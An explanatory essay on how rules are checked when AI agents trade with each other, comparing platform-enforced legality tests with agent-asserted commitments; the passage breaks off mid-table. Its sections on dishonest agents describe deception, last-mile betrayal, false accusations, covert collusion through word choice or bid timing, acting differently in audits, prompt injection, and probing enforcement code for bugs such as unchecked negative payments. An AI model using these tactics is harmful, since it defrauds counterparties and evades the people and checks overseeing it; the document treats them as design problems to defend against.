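# Who checks the rules when AI agents deal with each other: environment-enforced and agent-asserted rules compared

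## What a rule is in an agent-to-agent protocol, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal in a repeated loop. Most new agents run on a large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes how the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before planning again. An agent works for a principal, the person or organisation whose goals it serves. When one company's purchasing agent buys from another company's sales agent, the two principals want different things, and neither can look inside the other's program.

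Agents that deal with one another need a protocol, a set of conventions for how agents find each other, what a message looks like and which moves may follow which. They also need an environment, the shared system through which they act. It carries their messages and payments and records what happened. Game engines, online marketplaces and blockchain ledgers (records of transactions that many computers keep in common) are all environments.

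A protocol can enforce the form of a message without checking whether its content is true. A2A, for example, is an open standard for handing tasks from one agent to another, backed by more than 150 organisations (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). An agent that tries to cancel a finished task gets an error back (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026), so the order of steps does not depend on trust. But the receiver still has to trust what a message says. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) describes an agent that asks another for a $120 refund, saying that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on the order and that the refund tests passed. The receiving agent has only the sender's word for either claim. A digital signature would prove who sent the message, but not that its claims are true. Even an honest message in the right format can mislead, because a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised"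 may mean one thing to the sender's company and another to the receiver's, as Reid and colleagues point out.

### Who states the rule, who checks it, who acts on a breach

Researchers on multi-agent systems call rules for agents "norms" and define them precisely. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) defines a norm as an obligation or a prohibition, the condition under which it applies, and the action it governs. In its example, three delivery robots work in a building, and a norm prohibits each robot from moving into an office (the action) while another robot is there (the condition).

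That definition leaves open who notices when a robot breaks the rule and what happens next. For any rule between agents, we can therefore ask who states it, who checks whether agents keep it, and who acts on a breach. The answers can differ. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with separate roles for these jobs. A Legislator writes and revises the rules, a Detector notices conduct that falls under them, an Evaluator decides whether the conduct was a violation and what should follow, and an Executor applies the penalty. Checking thus includes both noticing and judging, and a system may be good at one and poor at the other. Whoever acts on breaches may also need a rule, as a small example program in the paper shows. An agent called Alice has three seconds to bring about a result. If she misses the deadline, a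 second agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply a fine, and if he fails to do so, he is removed from the system.

A rule is environment-enforced if something outside the agents checks and applies it, whatever the agents say or intend. The agents may have written the rule themselves, as when two agree on a price and a ledger then transfers exactly that amount. An agent-asserted rule exists because agents state it, and it holds only if they follow it or police each other. Many working designs fall between the two. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that checks each message between two negotiating agents against a schema and a list of conditions before forwarding it. The software blocks malformed offers, but a false, well-formed statement about what the goods are worth to the buyer can still get through. Reputation, a record of an agent's past conduct that others use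 to decide how to treat it, can also combine both kinds of rule, since a platform may publish the scores while the agents supply the ratings and choose whom to avoid.

### Preventing a breach and punishing one

Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible because the environment does not carry it out. Sanctioning lets the violation happen, then detects and penalizes it. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a thesis on how institutions constrain agents, illustrates both with the rule that railway passengers must pay. A barrier that opens only for ticket holders regiments the rule, while a fine for travelling without a ticket sanctions violations. King argues that regimentation isn't possible for every rule and that it allows no exceptions in an emergency, such as when a driver has good reason to break the speed limit.

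Sanctions do not always deter breaches. Suppose an agent gains *g* from a breach, the institution catches it with probability *p*, and it loses *s* if caught. An agent that considers only expected gains has reason to breach whenever *g* is larger than *p* × *s*. A heavy penalty may therefore deter less than a light one if it is imposed much less often. Sanctions also work only insofar as agents value what the institution controls, as Ghoroghi (2026) notes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*. For example, a marketplace ban does little to deter an agent that already plans to leave.

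Before anyone can apply a sanction, someone has to decide that an agent broke a rule. An arbiter is a party or program outside the dispute that makes this decision. For a rule about account balances, the ledger's arithmetic is enough to decide. When the two sides give conflicting accounts, the arbiter has to weigh evidence, and Reid and colleagues suggest naming the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period in contracts or platform terms. Without an agreed procedure, each principal can insist that its agent behaved correctly, and the dispute remains unresolved.

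Much of what agents tell each other is cheap talk, a term from game theory for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an agent that misstates its position to win a deal. Cheap talk can be true, but the listener can't tell from the message alone, because an honest seller and a dishonest one can both say "these data are excellent". A promise is also cheap talk unless a record or a penalty is attached to it, as with a commitment or a smart contract. A commitment is a public record that one agent owes another a stated result under a stated condition, and a smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them only as its code allows.

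### A dataset for 100 credits

Suppose a seller agent offers a year of rainfall measurements, and a buyer agent agrees to pay 100 credits for them. They meet on a platform that keeps every agent's account. Four rules govern the sale:

1. The balance rule: nobody spends more than their balance.
2. The delivery rule: payment follows delivery.
3. The accuracy rule: the data are accurate.
4. The resale rule: the buyer does not resell them.

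The platform can see everything it needs to check the balance rule. Every payment passes through its accounts, so a buyer with 80 credits cannot pay 100, whatever either agent writes.

Whether the platform can check the delivery rule depends on the route the file takes. If it passes through the platform, the platform can hold the 100 credits until the file arrives and then release them. If the seller sends the buyer a private link instead, the platform has only the seller's message that the data was sent and the buyer's message that nothing arrived, with no way to tell which is true. The protocol that Ghosh proposes applies this distinction by treating a claim as unproven unless it rests on records from a party other than the sender. A designer can therefore make the delivery rule checkable by routing the file through the platform, without making either agent more honest. The platform's record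 would then show only that a file arrived, not whether it contained what the buyer paid for.

A record is not enough to check the accuracy rule. Software can confirm that the file opens and has 365 rows, but it can't tell from the platform alone whether the figures match the rain that fell. An arbiter has to compare them with another source and decide how much error the word "accurate" allows. The difficulty of this work depends on the goods. Reid and colleagues contrast software, where a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where verification takes a qualified practitioner. If the seller had offered code with an agreed set of tests, the environment could have enforced much of the accuracy rule.

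Resale happens where the monitor can't see it. Criado and Such give two reasons why a monitor misses some actions. The first is cost. Speed cameras, for example, are expensive, so traffic authorities put a few of them at critical spots. The second is that the action takes place outside the institution, like a black-market deal, although its effects may show up inside later, when the seller tries to launder the money. A copy of the rainfall data offered for sale on the same platform would be such an effect.

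A monitor that sees only some of the agents' actions can infer some of the violations it missed. In simulations with up to 500 agents, Criado and Such gave a monitor a 20% chance of observing any one action. An ordinary monitor detected 18% of violations. One that also inferred missing actions from the observed ones identified the specific act behind 50% of violations, and established that another 6% had occurred without identifying the act. The method requires a full list of the actions open to each agent and a world that changes only through those actions. Neither condition holds for a buyer that can copy a file to any server.

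Making the buyer prove its innocence would not help either. Ghosh notes that the protocol cannot establish that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to disclose. A buyer can produce evidence of a hundred proper transactions and leave out the resale. A fine large enough to deter resale may be more than the buyer can pay. By the arithmetic above, if a resale brings in 60 credits and the platform catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 600 credits, six times the price of the data, to make reselling unprofitable on average, and an agent may have only 50 credits in its account.

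### What a dishonest agent can do

The test for any of these designs is what happens when an agent is deceptive, meaning that it makes false statements or breaks promises when doing so serves its goal. This definition describes only conduct, whether or not a language model has humanlike intentions.

In A2A, an agent describes its own identity, skills and address in a file called an agent card, so a deceptive seller can list a skill it lacks. *InterSAGE* (2026) argues that protocols increasingly specify how agents exchange messages but not how an agent proves that its advertised capabilities are genuine, and it proposes an additional layer of trust checks.

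An agent may also break a promise. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. For example, a seller could deliver twenty cheap datasets as promised, then take payment for an expensive one without delivering it. It may then return under a new name. Reputation works only if identity persists, because an agent that can open a new account can leave its record with the old one.

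The buyer can also accuse the seller falsely. It receives good data, complains that they are faulty and asks for its 100 credits back. This lie is meant to deceive the arbiter or the other agents who read the complaint, and every system that acts on complaints is vulnerable to it. False accusations don't affect rules that the environment enforces without relying on agents' reports, such as the balance rule.

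Finally, agents may collude. Ten accounts under one owner can buy from each other and leave high ratings, or a seller can make a deal with the agent that judges its data. Reid and colleagues distinguish open agreement from two less obvious forms of collusion. Agents can settle into a shared strategy just by watching each other's prices, or they can pass signals through word choice or the timing of bids. Only open agreement is easy to see in a message log.

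An honest error can look the same from outside. Ghosh notes that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, so a seller agent may announce a delivery after the upload failed. The two sides may have meant different things by "accurate". Or an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page that the seller agent read (prompt injection), so that the false claims serve the attacker rather than the seller's principal. The buyer's loss is the same in every case, but the remedy may differ. A block on overspending stops both mistakes and fraud. A fine does little to correct a mistaken program unless a principal who can repair or replace it has to pay. An arbiter can establish that a statement was false without knowing why.

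### Three ways to respond

One approach, called regimentation, is for the environment to prevent violations by carrying out only permitted actions. Electronic institutions, which are software that admits agents to fixed roles and holds them to each role's rules, have long used it. Ghoroghi wants such a check between the agents that run a building and its physical equipment, so that forbidden commands never execute. A second approach leaves the agents to state the rules, watch each other and respond to breaches. Yan and colleagues favour moving enforcement towards the agents, arguing that a central authority becomes impractical in large distributed systems and that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy. A third approach, between these two, is for an outside institution to let agents act and punish violations.

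The delivery rule works very differently under these three approaches. Under prevention, the platform holds the buyer's 100 credits until the file arrives. If the agents enforce the rule themselves, the buyer refuses to pay until it has the data, and it warns others about a seller that fails to deliver. Under the middle course, the seller leaves a deposit with the platform and can take the money at once, but it loses the deposit if an arbiter finds that no data came.

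## The case for letting the environment check every action

If the platform releases the buyer's 100 credits only when the rainfall file arrives, the buyer does not need to know whether the seller is honest. This is the main attraction of environment-enforced rules. The guarantee comes from the platform's code, so it stays the same when a principal swaps its agent for a newer model or an attacker takes it over.

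Without checks by the environment, we have to rely on what we know about the agents, and that knowledge is unreliable. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that capable models can comply in tests while pursuing other objectives elsewhere, and that safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour once it has emerged. A buyer that trusts a seller because it passed an audit is assuming that the seller will keep behaving as it did in the audit, an assumption that isn't needed when the platform checks every payment.

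### How a legality test works

The environment keeps a state, a full record of how things stand. In the dataset sale, the state includes every agent's balance. An agent proposes an action, such as a payment, and the environment applies a legality test to the action and the current state together. If the action passes, a transition rule computes the new state. If it fails, the state stays as it was. Write *s*ₜ for the state after *t* proposals, *a*ₜ for the next proposed action, *L* for the test and *T* for the transition rule. Then:

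- *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) if *L*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) passes
- *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ if it fails

Agents can propose anything. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a contest between language-model agents, defines the possible actions as every text a model could generate, and the admissible actions as a much smaller set that depends on the player and the state. A smart contract on a blockchain also tests whether an action is admissible.

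Suppose the designer wants some property *P* to hold at all times. The designer only needs to check that *P* is true in the starting state and that every legal action preserves it, meaning that if *P* is true in *s* and *a* is legal in *s*, then *P* is true in *T*(*s*, *a*). *P* is then true in every state the environment reaches, however long the run, because a proposal that fails changes nothing and one that passes leads to another state where *P* is true. Computer scientists call such a property an invariant.

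This argument does not depend on the agents' goals, honesty or skill. It covers every possible sequence of proposals, including the one the most cunning agent would choose, so the designer does not have to guess which tricks agents will try.

The balance rule is the invariant that no balance is below zero. Say the buyer has 120 credits and the seller has none. A payment of *x* credits is legal if *x* is greater than zero and no larger than the sender's balance. The buyer can pay 100 for the rainfall data because 100 is less than 120, and this leaves the buyer with 20 and the seller with 100. The buyer then tries to pay a second seller 100. The environment rejects this payment because 100 is more than 20, and the balances don't change. The buyer may write that a deposit is on its way or that its principal has approved an overdraft, but neither message affects the comparison between 100 and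 20. Any legal payment leaves the sender with zero or more and the receiver with more than before, so no series of legal payments can push anyone below zero.

This argument holds only if the platform's code is correct. Suppose the programmer forgets to require that the payment *x* be greater than zero. The buyer, with 20 credits left, proposes to pay the seller −150. Because −150 is less than 20, the payment passes, and the buyer's balance rises to 170 while the seller's falls to −50. The platform must also test each payment and update the balances in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a buyer with 120 credits could send two payments of 100 at the same moment, and if the platform tests both before subtracting either, both pass and the buyer ends at −80. The platform also has to verify who is proposing each payment, and there must be no other way to change a balance, such as an administrator's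 password that an agent could steal.

A designer can look for all these faults without knowing which agents will use the platform. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) cites a system by He and Yu that keeps the records of long-running agents consistent. An automated check of the system's specification covered 2.8 million reachable states and found no violation of its invariants. Checking a language model this way would be far harder, because its input can be any text.

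An invariant can only describe what the platform's state contains. It can't cover the accuracy of the rainfall data, because the state doesn't include the rain itself. The platform could record an arbiter's verdict on the data and release the money only if the verdict is favourable. This would guarantee that payment follows the verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

### Electronic institutions

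Researchers built environments of this kind for software agents long before language models could negotiate. In the early 2000s, Marc Esteva and colleagues developed electronic institutions, which work rather like an auction house. Every agent enters in a role, such as buyer, seller or auctioneer. The designer divides the activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment, and writes a script for each scene that sets which roles may send which messages, and when. For example, a buyer may bid only after the auctioneer has announced a price. A message that doesn't fit the script has no effect. The environment also controls movement between scenes, so an agent that has not won a bid cannot enter the payment scene to collect the goods.

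This applies the legality test to conversation. The state records which scene each agent is in and what the agents have said there. Each message is a proposed action, and the script defines which messages are legal.

Such institutions ran on AMELI, a middleware layer between the agents and their shared world. Agents submitted their messages to AMELI instead of sending them directly to each other. AMELI checked each message against the script and passed it on if it was admissible. According to Marsden and colleagues, AMELI enforced an institution's specification regardless of how the agents worked internally. The institution could therefore admit strangers' agents, however they were written, without examining them first.

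Older evidence from economics suggests that an institution can produce much of what we tend to credit to its participants. Marsden and colleagues point to an experiment from about thirty years ago in which Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in an auction with programs that made random bids. The auction still allocated goods about as efficiently. In GovSim, by contrast, language models share a common resource, and the results collapse when weaker models take part. Marsden and colleagues attribute the difference to GovSim's environment, which enforces none of the outcomes on which it scores the agents.

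Pierucci and colleagues have revived electronic institutions for language-model agents. Their "governance graph" defines who can act, what others can observe and which actions are penalised. It relies on those penalties for much of its enforcement, more than AMELI did.

### Game engines

Researchers use the same design when they compare language models through games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on the data-science site Kaggle where models play chess, poker and Werewolf against one another. For each game, a specification lists what the players observe and which actions they may take, and a program called an interpreter validates the moves and updates the state. If a model loses track of where its knight stands, the interpreter still checks its move against the position in the engine. In the *MINDGAMES* contest, 76 teams submitted 944 agents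 to play four other games. The simulator holds the true state, including anything hidden from the players, and gives each player a text description of the part that player may see.

Models often lose track of which actions are legal. In Game Arena's chess matches, the prompt gives the current position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves. The strongest Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. One frequent error was proposing a move that left the model's own king in check. The weak players lost more games, but the engine never carried out an illegal move, so their errors did not corrupt the board.

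An engine still has to do something when a player fails to produce a legal move. The two platforms handle this in several ways:

| Game | What follows an illegal move |
|---|---|
| Chess (Game Arena) | Up to three retries, with no explanation of the error, then loss of the game |
| Poker (Game Arena) | One retry, then the engine checks for the player, or folds if there is a bet to answer |
| Werewolf (Game Arena) | Retries up to a limit when the engine cannot read the answer, then loss of the turn |
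| Colonel Blotto, a contest over troop allocation (MindGames) | One retry, then loss of the game |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma (MindGames) | No retry; the engine enters "cooperate" for the player |
| Codenames, a word-clue game (MindGames) | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf (MindGames) | In a vote, one retry, then removal of the player; the engine silently corrects other errors |

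These responses affect who wins. In the final stage of the MindGames contest, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The top-ranked agent among the smaller models made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129 of them and forfeited 61. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly measured how well agents survived other players' errors. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the engine turned every unreadable answer into cooperation. This default puts that player at a disadvantage, because if one player cooperates and the other defects, the defector scores 5 points and the cooperator scores 0. A marketplace that treated an unreadable reply as acceptance would have a similar weakness, since a deceptive seller could profit by sending messages that confuse the buyer's agent.

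### Bluffing with legal moves

Whether a poker bet is legal depends on whose turn it is and how many chips the player has, not on the player's cards, so a legality check allows bluffs as well as honest raises. In Game Arena's poker matches, Grok 4, which finished third of ten models, re-raised 56.7% of the time when its opponent opened with a raise, and it re-raised its worst hands more often than the Claude models re-raised overall.

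In games with conversation, the environment may accept anything a player says. In the formal model of the prisoner's dilemma in *MINDGAMES*, any text is admissible during the talking phase. A player can promise to cooperate and then defect, and both the promise and the defection are legal moves.

The game Werewolf depends on lying. A few players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. By day everyone debates and votes to expel a suspect. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a nine-player version with very strict enforcement. Only the game engine stores the true roles. A validator checks every action, and the software replaces any that fail with a safe legal action where it can. An ordinary villager therefore cannot use the power of the seer, who may learn one other player's role each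 night, but any player can claim to be the seer. In 200 games under the basic set-up, the villagers' side won 20.5% of the time against three werewolves. When the system gave all the agents running estimates of who held which role, the villagers' side won 39%. Gao and colleagues could not establish why, and giving the estimates to the werewolves alone helped the villagers' side more than giving them to the villagers' side alone.

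The Werewolf engine holds the true roles, so it could block these lies by, for example, rejecting the statement "I am the seer" from a werewolf. Every claim that got through would then be proven true, and the werewolves would have little chance of winning. Game designers let false statements pass because deception is part of the game. The data platform cannot block false claims this way because it does not hold the true rainfall figures.

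A strategy that uses only legal moves and no lies can still produce a result the designers did not want. In trials of Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that the seer could reveal its role at once and rely on another player, the doctor, for protection every night. The engine enforced the rules correctly, but the rules left the werewolves with no good response, and the villagers' side won 73.4% of test games. After changes to the voting, speaking and protection rules, the villagers' side won 56.7%.

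### The settlement experiment

Electronic institutions were supposed to work whatever agents joined them. Marsden and colleagues note that earlier researchers had argued for this based on the institutions' design, and set out to test it by damaging, replacing and misleading the agents while leaving the institution unchanged.

Their setting is Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants draw water, dig ore and haul it to a store. Every attempted act goes to an institution, a program that compares it with the state of the simulated world. The institution either enters the act in a permanent ledger or refuses it with a machine-readable reason. Separate programs, which the paper calls minds, choose what each inhabitant does. A mind's "beliefs" are simply the statements it has stored for use in choosing actions. Before the experiments began, the researchers fixed five properties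 that the institution should preserve:

1. There is one accepted history, which no inhabitant can privately rewrite.
2. Every invalid act meets a refusal that states the reason.
3. An inhabitant's duties can be recovered from the institution's record alone.
4. The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
5. The institution never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

All five properties held in every run, but some of the runs tested them much harder than others.

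In the first experiment, the researchers removed parts of the minds. Removing the filter that decides which observations a mind stores did the most damage. The average number of stored beliefs rose from 817 to 44,021, and the number of accepted acts in a simulated week fell from 16.7 to 5.7. Although the experiment tested the minds severely, it was a weak test of the institution, because no inhabitant attempted an invalid act in any of the 21 runs.

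The researchers then shut the minds down mid-task and restarted them ten simulated minutes later as fresh sessions. The restarted minds learned their duties from the institution's record. The first accepted act came twenty simulated minutes after the shutdown, and no work was counted twice.

Next, a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, took over all five inhabitants. Over twelve runs it made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, and none was false. This reflects well on the model, but it barely tested the institution, which never had a false claim to reject. Marsden and colleagues therefore describe the fifth property only as "held", and the other four as "load-tested". The model also coped better with refusals. When another inhabitant had reserved a resource, the model gave up after one to three refusals, while the original minds tried about 41 times.

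In the last of these experiments, an outside source lied to every inhabitant, reporting a batch of goods that had never existed. Minds set to trust the source stored the claim and made between 837 and 961 attempts per run to act on it. Minds that skipped the trust check did about the same. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts. Minds set to distrust the source rejected the claim and wasted no effort on it. The check on actions kept the false claim out of the ledger, but the inhabitants who believed it still did a week of futile work. A buyer on the data platform is in the same position, because the balance rule limits what a lying seller can make it spend but not how long it negotiates over data that do not exist.

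The institution did much worse when it had to judge something it had not observed directly. In separate experiments without language models, saboteurs cut the supports of mine faces at night, and the faces collapsed days later. A tribunal, part of the institution's software, had to decide what had happened from tool marks and the inhabitants' stored beliefs. It examined a collapsed face closely only if the collapse was unexpected. Because it treated every warning sign as old, including signs that had appeared overnight, it skipped the close examination in cases of sabotage and went on to other explanations, such as poor maintenance by an innocent worker. Of 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces, 44 blamed an innocent party, 35 were correct and 28 left the collapse unexplained.

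The researchers then changed one rule so that each warning sign carried a record of the reading it had replaced, which let the tribunal tell a sudden alarm from a standing one. False accusations fell to 4 and correct verdicts rose to 75, while unexplained cases stayed at 28. When the researchers corrupted half or more of these records in a later experiment, false accusations rose about tenfold. The tribunal still issued as many verdicts as before, and one of the measures meant to monitor its health improved.

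The tribunal's verdicts also depended on the quality of the other evidence. When the researchers made the tool marks unreadable, the tribunal blamed innocents in 60 of 102 cases. When they also withheld the inhabitants' beliefs, it left all 102 cases unexplained and accused nobody falsely. But the beliefs became useful once the researchers added a truthful eyewitness, whose testimony let the tribunal name the actual saboteur in 16 cases where it had previously named none.

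The environment gave a strong guarantee for acts it could compare with its own record, but not for verdicts reached by inference, which can be wrong even when nobody tampers with the arbiter.

The five properties held, which is useful to know even though the researchers designed the institution to preserve them. Marsden and colleagues point out that databases are also designed to stay consistent, and that it is still worth finding out whether they do so under load. This seems right, because the invariant argument assumes that the test has no bugs and can't be bypassed, and thousands of refused attempts are some evidence for both assumptions.

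The paper acknowledges that these results are not evidence about a determined adversary. None of the experiments gave a capable agent a reason to look for a way around the institution. The deceived inhabitants sent nearly the same invalid request hundreds of times. A deceptive agent would vary its requests, probe for a flaw such as the missing check on negative payments, or act through a channel the institution does not cover. The results also come from one simulated world and one replacement model, with three runs in each condition of the experiments on minds.

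### Rules that require an act

Regimentation can stop an agent from acting, but it cannot make the agent act. By the invariant argument, if nobody ever acts, the state never changes, so every invariant that was true at the start remains true. The legality test therefore ensures only what computer scientists call safety, meaning that nothing bad happens, and not liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. In the settlement, the inhabitants with flooded memories did about a third of their normal work and drew less water than the settlement needed, while all five properties held.

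The usual reply is that a designer can turn many duties into conditions, as the platform does when it withholds payment until the file arrives. The seller can still choose not to deliver, but then it won't be paid. The platform also needs a deadline, or an unresponsive seller could lock up the buyer's 100 credits indefinitely.

An environment can also perform some acts itself. When a player fails to answer, the poker engine folds for them and the prisoner's dilemma engine enters "cooperate". Both can do this because the act only changes their own records. A refund is the same kind of act, so the platform can return the buyer's money without the seller's consent. For other work, the platform may be able to find someone else. The restarted minds in Copperhollow picked up their duties from the record, and a platform that keeps such a record could offer an abandoned task to another agent.

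These replies cover money and replaceable work, but they do not help a buyer who needed this seller's rainfall data on Friday for a flood forecast and gets a refund on Saturday. If only one agent can perform the act, the environment can only deter refusal by penalizing it, which is already a form of sanctioning.

### Justified exceptions

King's example of a driver who speeds in an emergency raises a different problem. The environment can work as designed and still produce the wrong result. Suppose a dam operator's agent has 80 credits and needs a storm dataset that costs 100. Most people would let it overdraw by 20 credits and settle the debt later, but the balance rule blocks the purchase.

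A designer can write exceptions into the legality test, for instance by allowing an overdraft of up to 50 credits in an emergency. But the platform then has to verify the emergency. If the buyer's word is enough, a deceptive buyer will declare an emergency whenever it runs short, and the exception becomes an agent-asserted rule inside an environment-enforced one. The test could instead require a signed approval from someone outside the deal, such as a flood authority. This would prevent a buyer from using the exception by lying, though an honest buyer may have to wait for the approval. The test can also include only the exceptions that somebody thought of beforehand.

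For the others, an institution can change its rules. King's thesis gives a formal account of when an act such as a vote validly changes a rule, including retroactive changes that undo the effects of a bad rule. Such a change could cancel a fine that the dam operator had paid for an overdraft, but it could not supply the data that the operator failed to buy during the storm.

The force of this objection therefore depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does compared with a wrongful act. For speeding, a rule that drivers can break and answer for afterwards is clearly better than a car that cannot exceed the limit. For spending money that does not exist, most platforms can tolerate a few unfair refusals. King makes a similar distinction within the thesis. Agents can break its rules of conduct, with penalties to discourage them. Its rules about how to change the rules are hard constraints,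 so a vote that does not follow the procedure changes nothing.

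## The case for letting agents state and police their own rules

The guarantees in Copperhollow depend on an institution that every inhabitant has to act through. Two companies whose agents trade with each other may share no such institution. Neither wants to run its business on the other's servers, and nobody has the authority to impose a checker on both. Defenders of agent-asserted rules treat this as the normal case. In *Argus*, Christie, Singh and Chopra call decentralisation a crucial requirement wherever agents represent more than one stakeholder, because each owner must be able to build its own agent and each agent must be able to act independently.

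Munindar Singh's *Commitments in multiagent systems* traces the appeal of regimentation to a habit of software engineers, who usually build a whole system from a single point of view and can control every part of it. In an open system, other people build the agents, and the agents and their users decide what to do, so the engineer can only specify what the agents owe one another.

Regimentation also needs a complete rule before anyone acts, and most promises are less definite than that. Singh considers it fair for a merchant to cancel an order and refund the money if a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but egregious for the merchant to cancel because it can now charge more. A legality test can allow only the excuses its designer listed beforehand, while someone who judges the cancellation afterwards doesn't need a list. More detail doesn't always improve a rule, either. A merchant could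 promise to ship the oldest item in its stock, but the customer could never check this, and the merchant would have to arrange its records and searches around the promise.

Privacy is another reason to avoid a central checker. A platform has to see every action it checks, so in the dataset sale it learns who is buying weather data and at what price. Two firms negotiating a confidential supply contract may not want a third party to have that kind of information about their deal.

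The agents may also know more than the monitor does. A buyer with a few rain gauges of its own can tell whether the rainfall figures are accurate, but the platform can't.

These arguments are stronger against a system that checks every action than against outside institutions in general. Companies that share no platform usually share a legal system, and an arbiter who steps in after a dispute sees only the disputed deal. The argument from local knowledge has another weakness, because a buyer that knows the data are good may still gain by saying they are bad.

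### Messages defined by what the sender believes

Agents that state their own rules have to agree on what counts as stating one. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, tried to settle this with a standard language. FIPA (2002) lists 22 types of message, such as "propose", "agree" and "refuse", and defines each by the agents' beliefs and intentions.

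The basic type is "inform". Let *i* be the sender, *j* the receiver and *p* a statement, and write *B* for "believes". The definition has two preconditions and an intended effect:

- *B*ᵢ *p*: the sender believes *p*.
- The sender does not believe that *j* already has an opinion about *p*.
- *B*ⱼ *p*: the effect the sender wants is that the receiver believes *p*.

Most of the other types build on this one. "Agree", for example, is an "inform" message about the sender's own intention, so a seller that agrees to deliver the rainfall file is only telling the buyer that it intends to. If no file arrives, the seller may still have followed the standard, because it could have intended to deliver the file when it agreed and changed its mind later.

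A lie breaks the FIPA standard, since any agent that uses a message type has to follow its definition. But the receiver has no way to detect the lie. Under FIPA, whether the receiver believes a message depends on whether it trusts the sender to be sincere and reliable, and in a negotiation that trust is in doubt.

Michael Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, turned this into the precise problem of determining whether a given program respects a language's defined meanings whenever it communicates. Checking the form of its messages is trivial, but checking "inform" requires proving that the program sends *p* only when it believes *p*. Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to a program. Reading the code may not help, because a program could store the word "raining" in a list named "beliefs" and never use it,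 or close the windows whenever it rains without storing any such word.

Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge defined only by the states of programs. An agent knows *p* if *p* is true in every state of the system that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. Suppose a seller's program sets the variable *sent* to 1 only after an upload has succeeded. Whenever *sent* is 1, the program knows in this sense that the upload succeeded. It can then be proved from the code that the program announces an upload only when it knows the upload happened.

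This makes verification possible for someone who has the code, but the proof starts from a logical description of all the programs in the system, and a buyer rarely gets to see the seller's. The definition is also strict. An agent can know only what is true, so a seller that honestly passes on figures from a faulty gauge would violate it.

Language models make it even harder to define messages by beliefs. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's knowledge as a black box, encoded in billions of connections. If a prompt names a new head of Google, the model can use the name in that session, but its underlying representation doesn't change. The model has no stored list of beliefs to compare a message with. Messages are also often in ordinary language, which is more ambiguous than FIPA's formal types. Even if someone could reliably read a model's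 beliefs, this would help the buyer only if the seller's principal allowed an inspection.

FIPA's standards were never adopted at the scale of the open web. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, mainly blame the agents of the time, which lacked the general reasoning needed for applications that would justify adopting such standards. If they are right, the standards' limited adoption is weak evidence against defining messages by beliefs, and the verification problem is a much better argument against it.

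### Messages defined by what the sender owes

Singh proposed defining a message by what the sender owes by sending it. The winning bidder at an auction owes the price when the hammer falls, whether or not the bidder meant to pay. To know this, others in the room need only know the conventions of the auction and what the bidder did.

A commitment, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), means that the debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition holds. An earlier version in Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) also includes the group within which the commitment arises. The group's norms apply to the commitment, and the group serves as a court of appeals if the two sides disagree.

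A commitment can exist without a matching intention. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats because it expects some passengers not to turn up. It is committed to every ticket holder, although it cannot intend to board them all, and it compensates those it leaves behind. To decide whether the airline kept its commitment to a particular passenger, nobody has to investigate what it expected.

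Statements of fact can create commitments too. A seller that says "these data are accurate" makes what Singh calls a dialectical commitment. If the figures are wrong, the claim fails, so judging the accuracy rule doesn't require knowing what the seller believed. Someone still has to find out how much rain fell.

Convention determines what a message commits its sender to. A price quote in a stock market may just report the last trade, while a merchant's quote is usually an offer to sell. Singh notes that such an offer might last 30 days between businesses and one minute for an airline ticket. Two honest agents that follow different conventions can therefore disagree about whether a commitment exists.

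### The delivery rule as a pair of commitments

Under the delivery rule, payment follows delivery. The buyer is therefore the debtor in this commitment:

C(buyer, seller, file delivered, 100 credits paid)

The seller has to deliver first, and it wants the buyer's promise before it does. Singh gives a formula for this kind of exchange, in which the condition of one commitment is that another commitment exists. Applied to the rainfall data, it becomes:

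C(seller, buyer, C(buyer, seller, file delivered, 100 credits paid), file delivered)

In words, the seller tells the buyer, "If you commit to paying on delivery, I will deliver." When the condition of a commitment comes true, the commitment becomes "detached", meaning that the debtor now owes the result outright. Suppose the buyer promises to pay within a day of delivery. The two commitments then develop as follows:

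| Event | Seller's commitment to deliver | Buyer's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|
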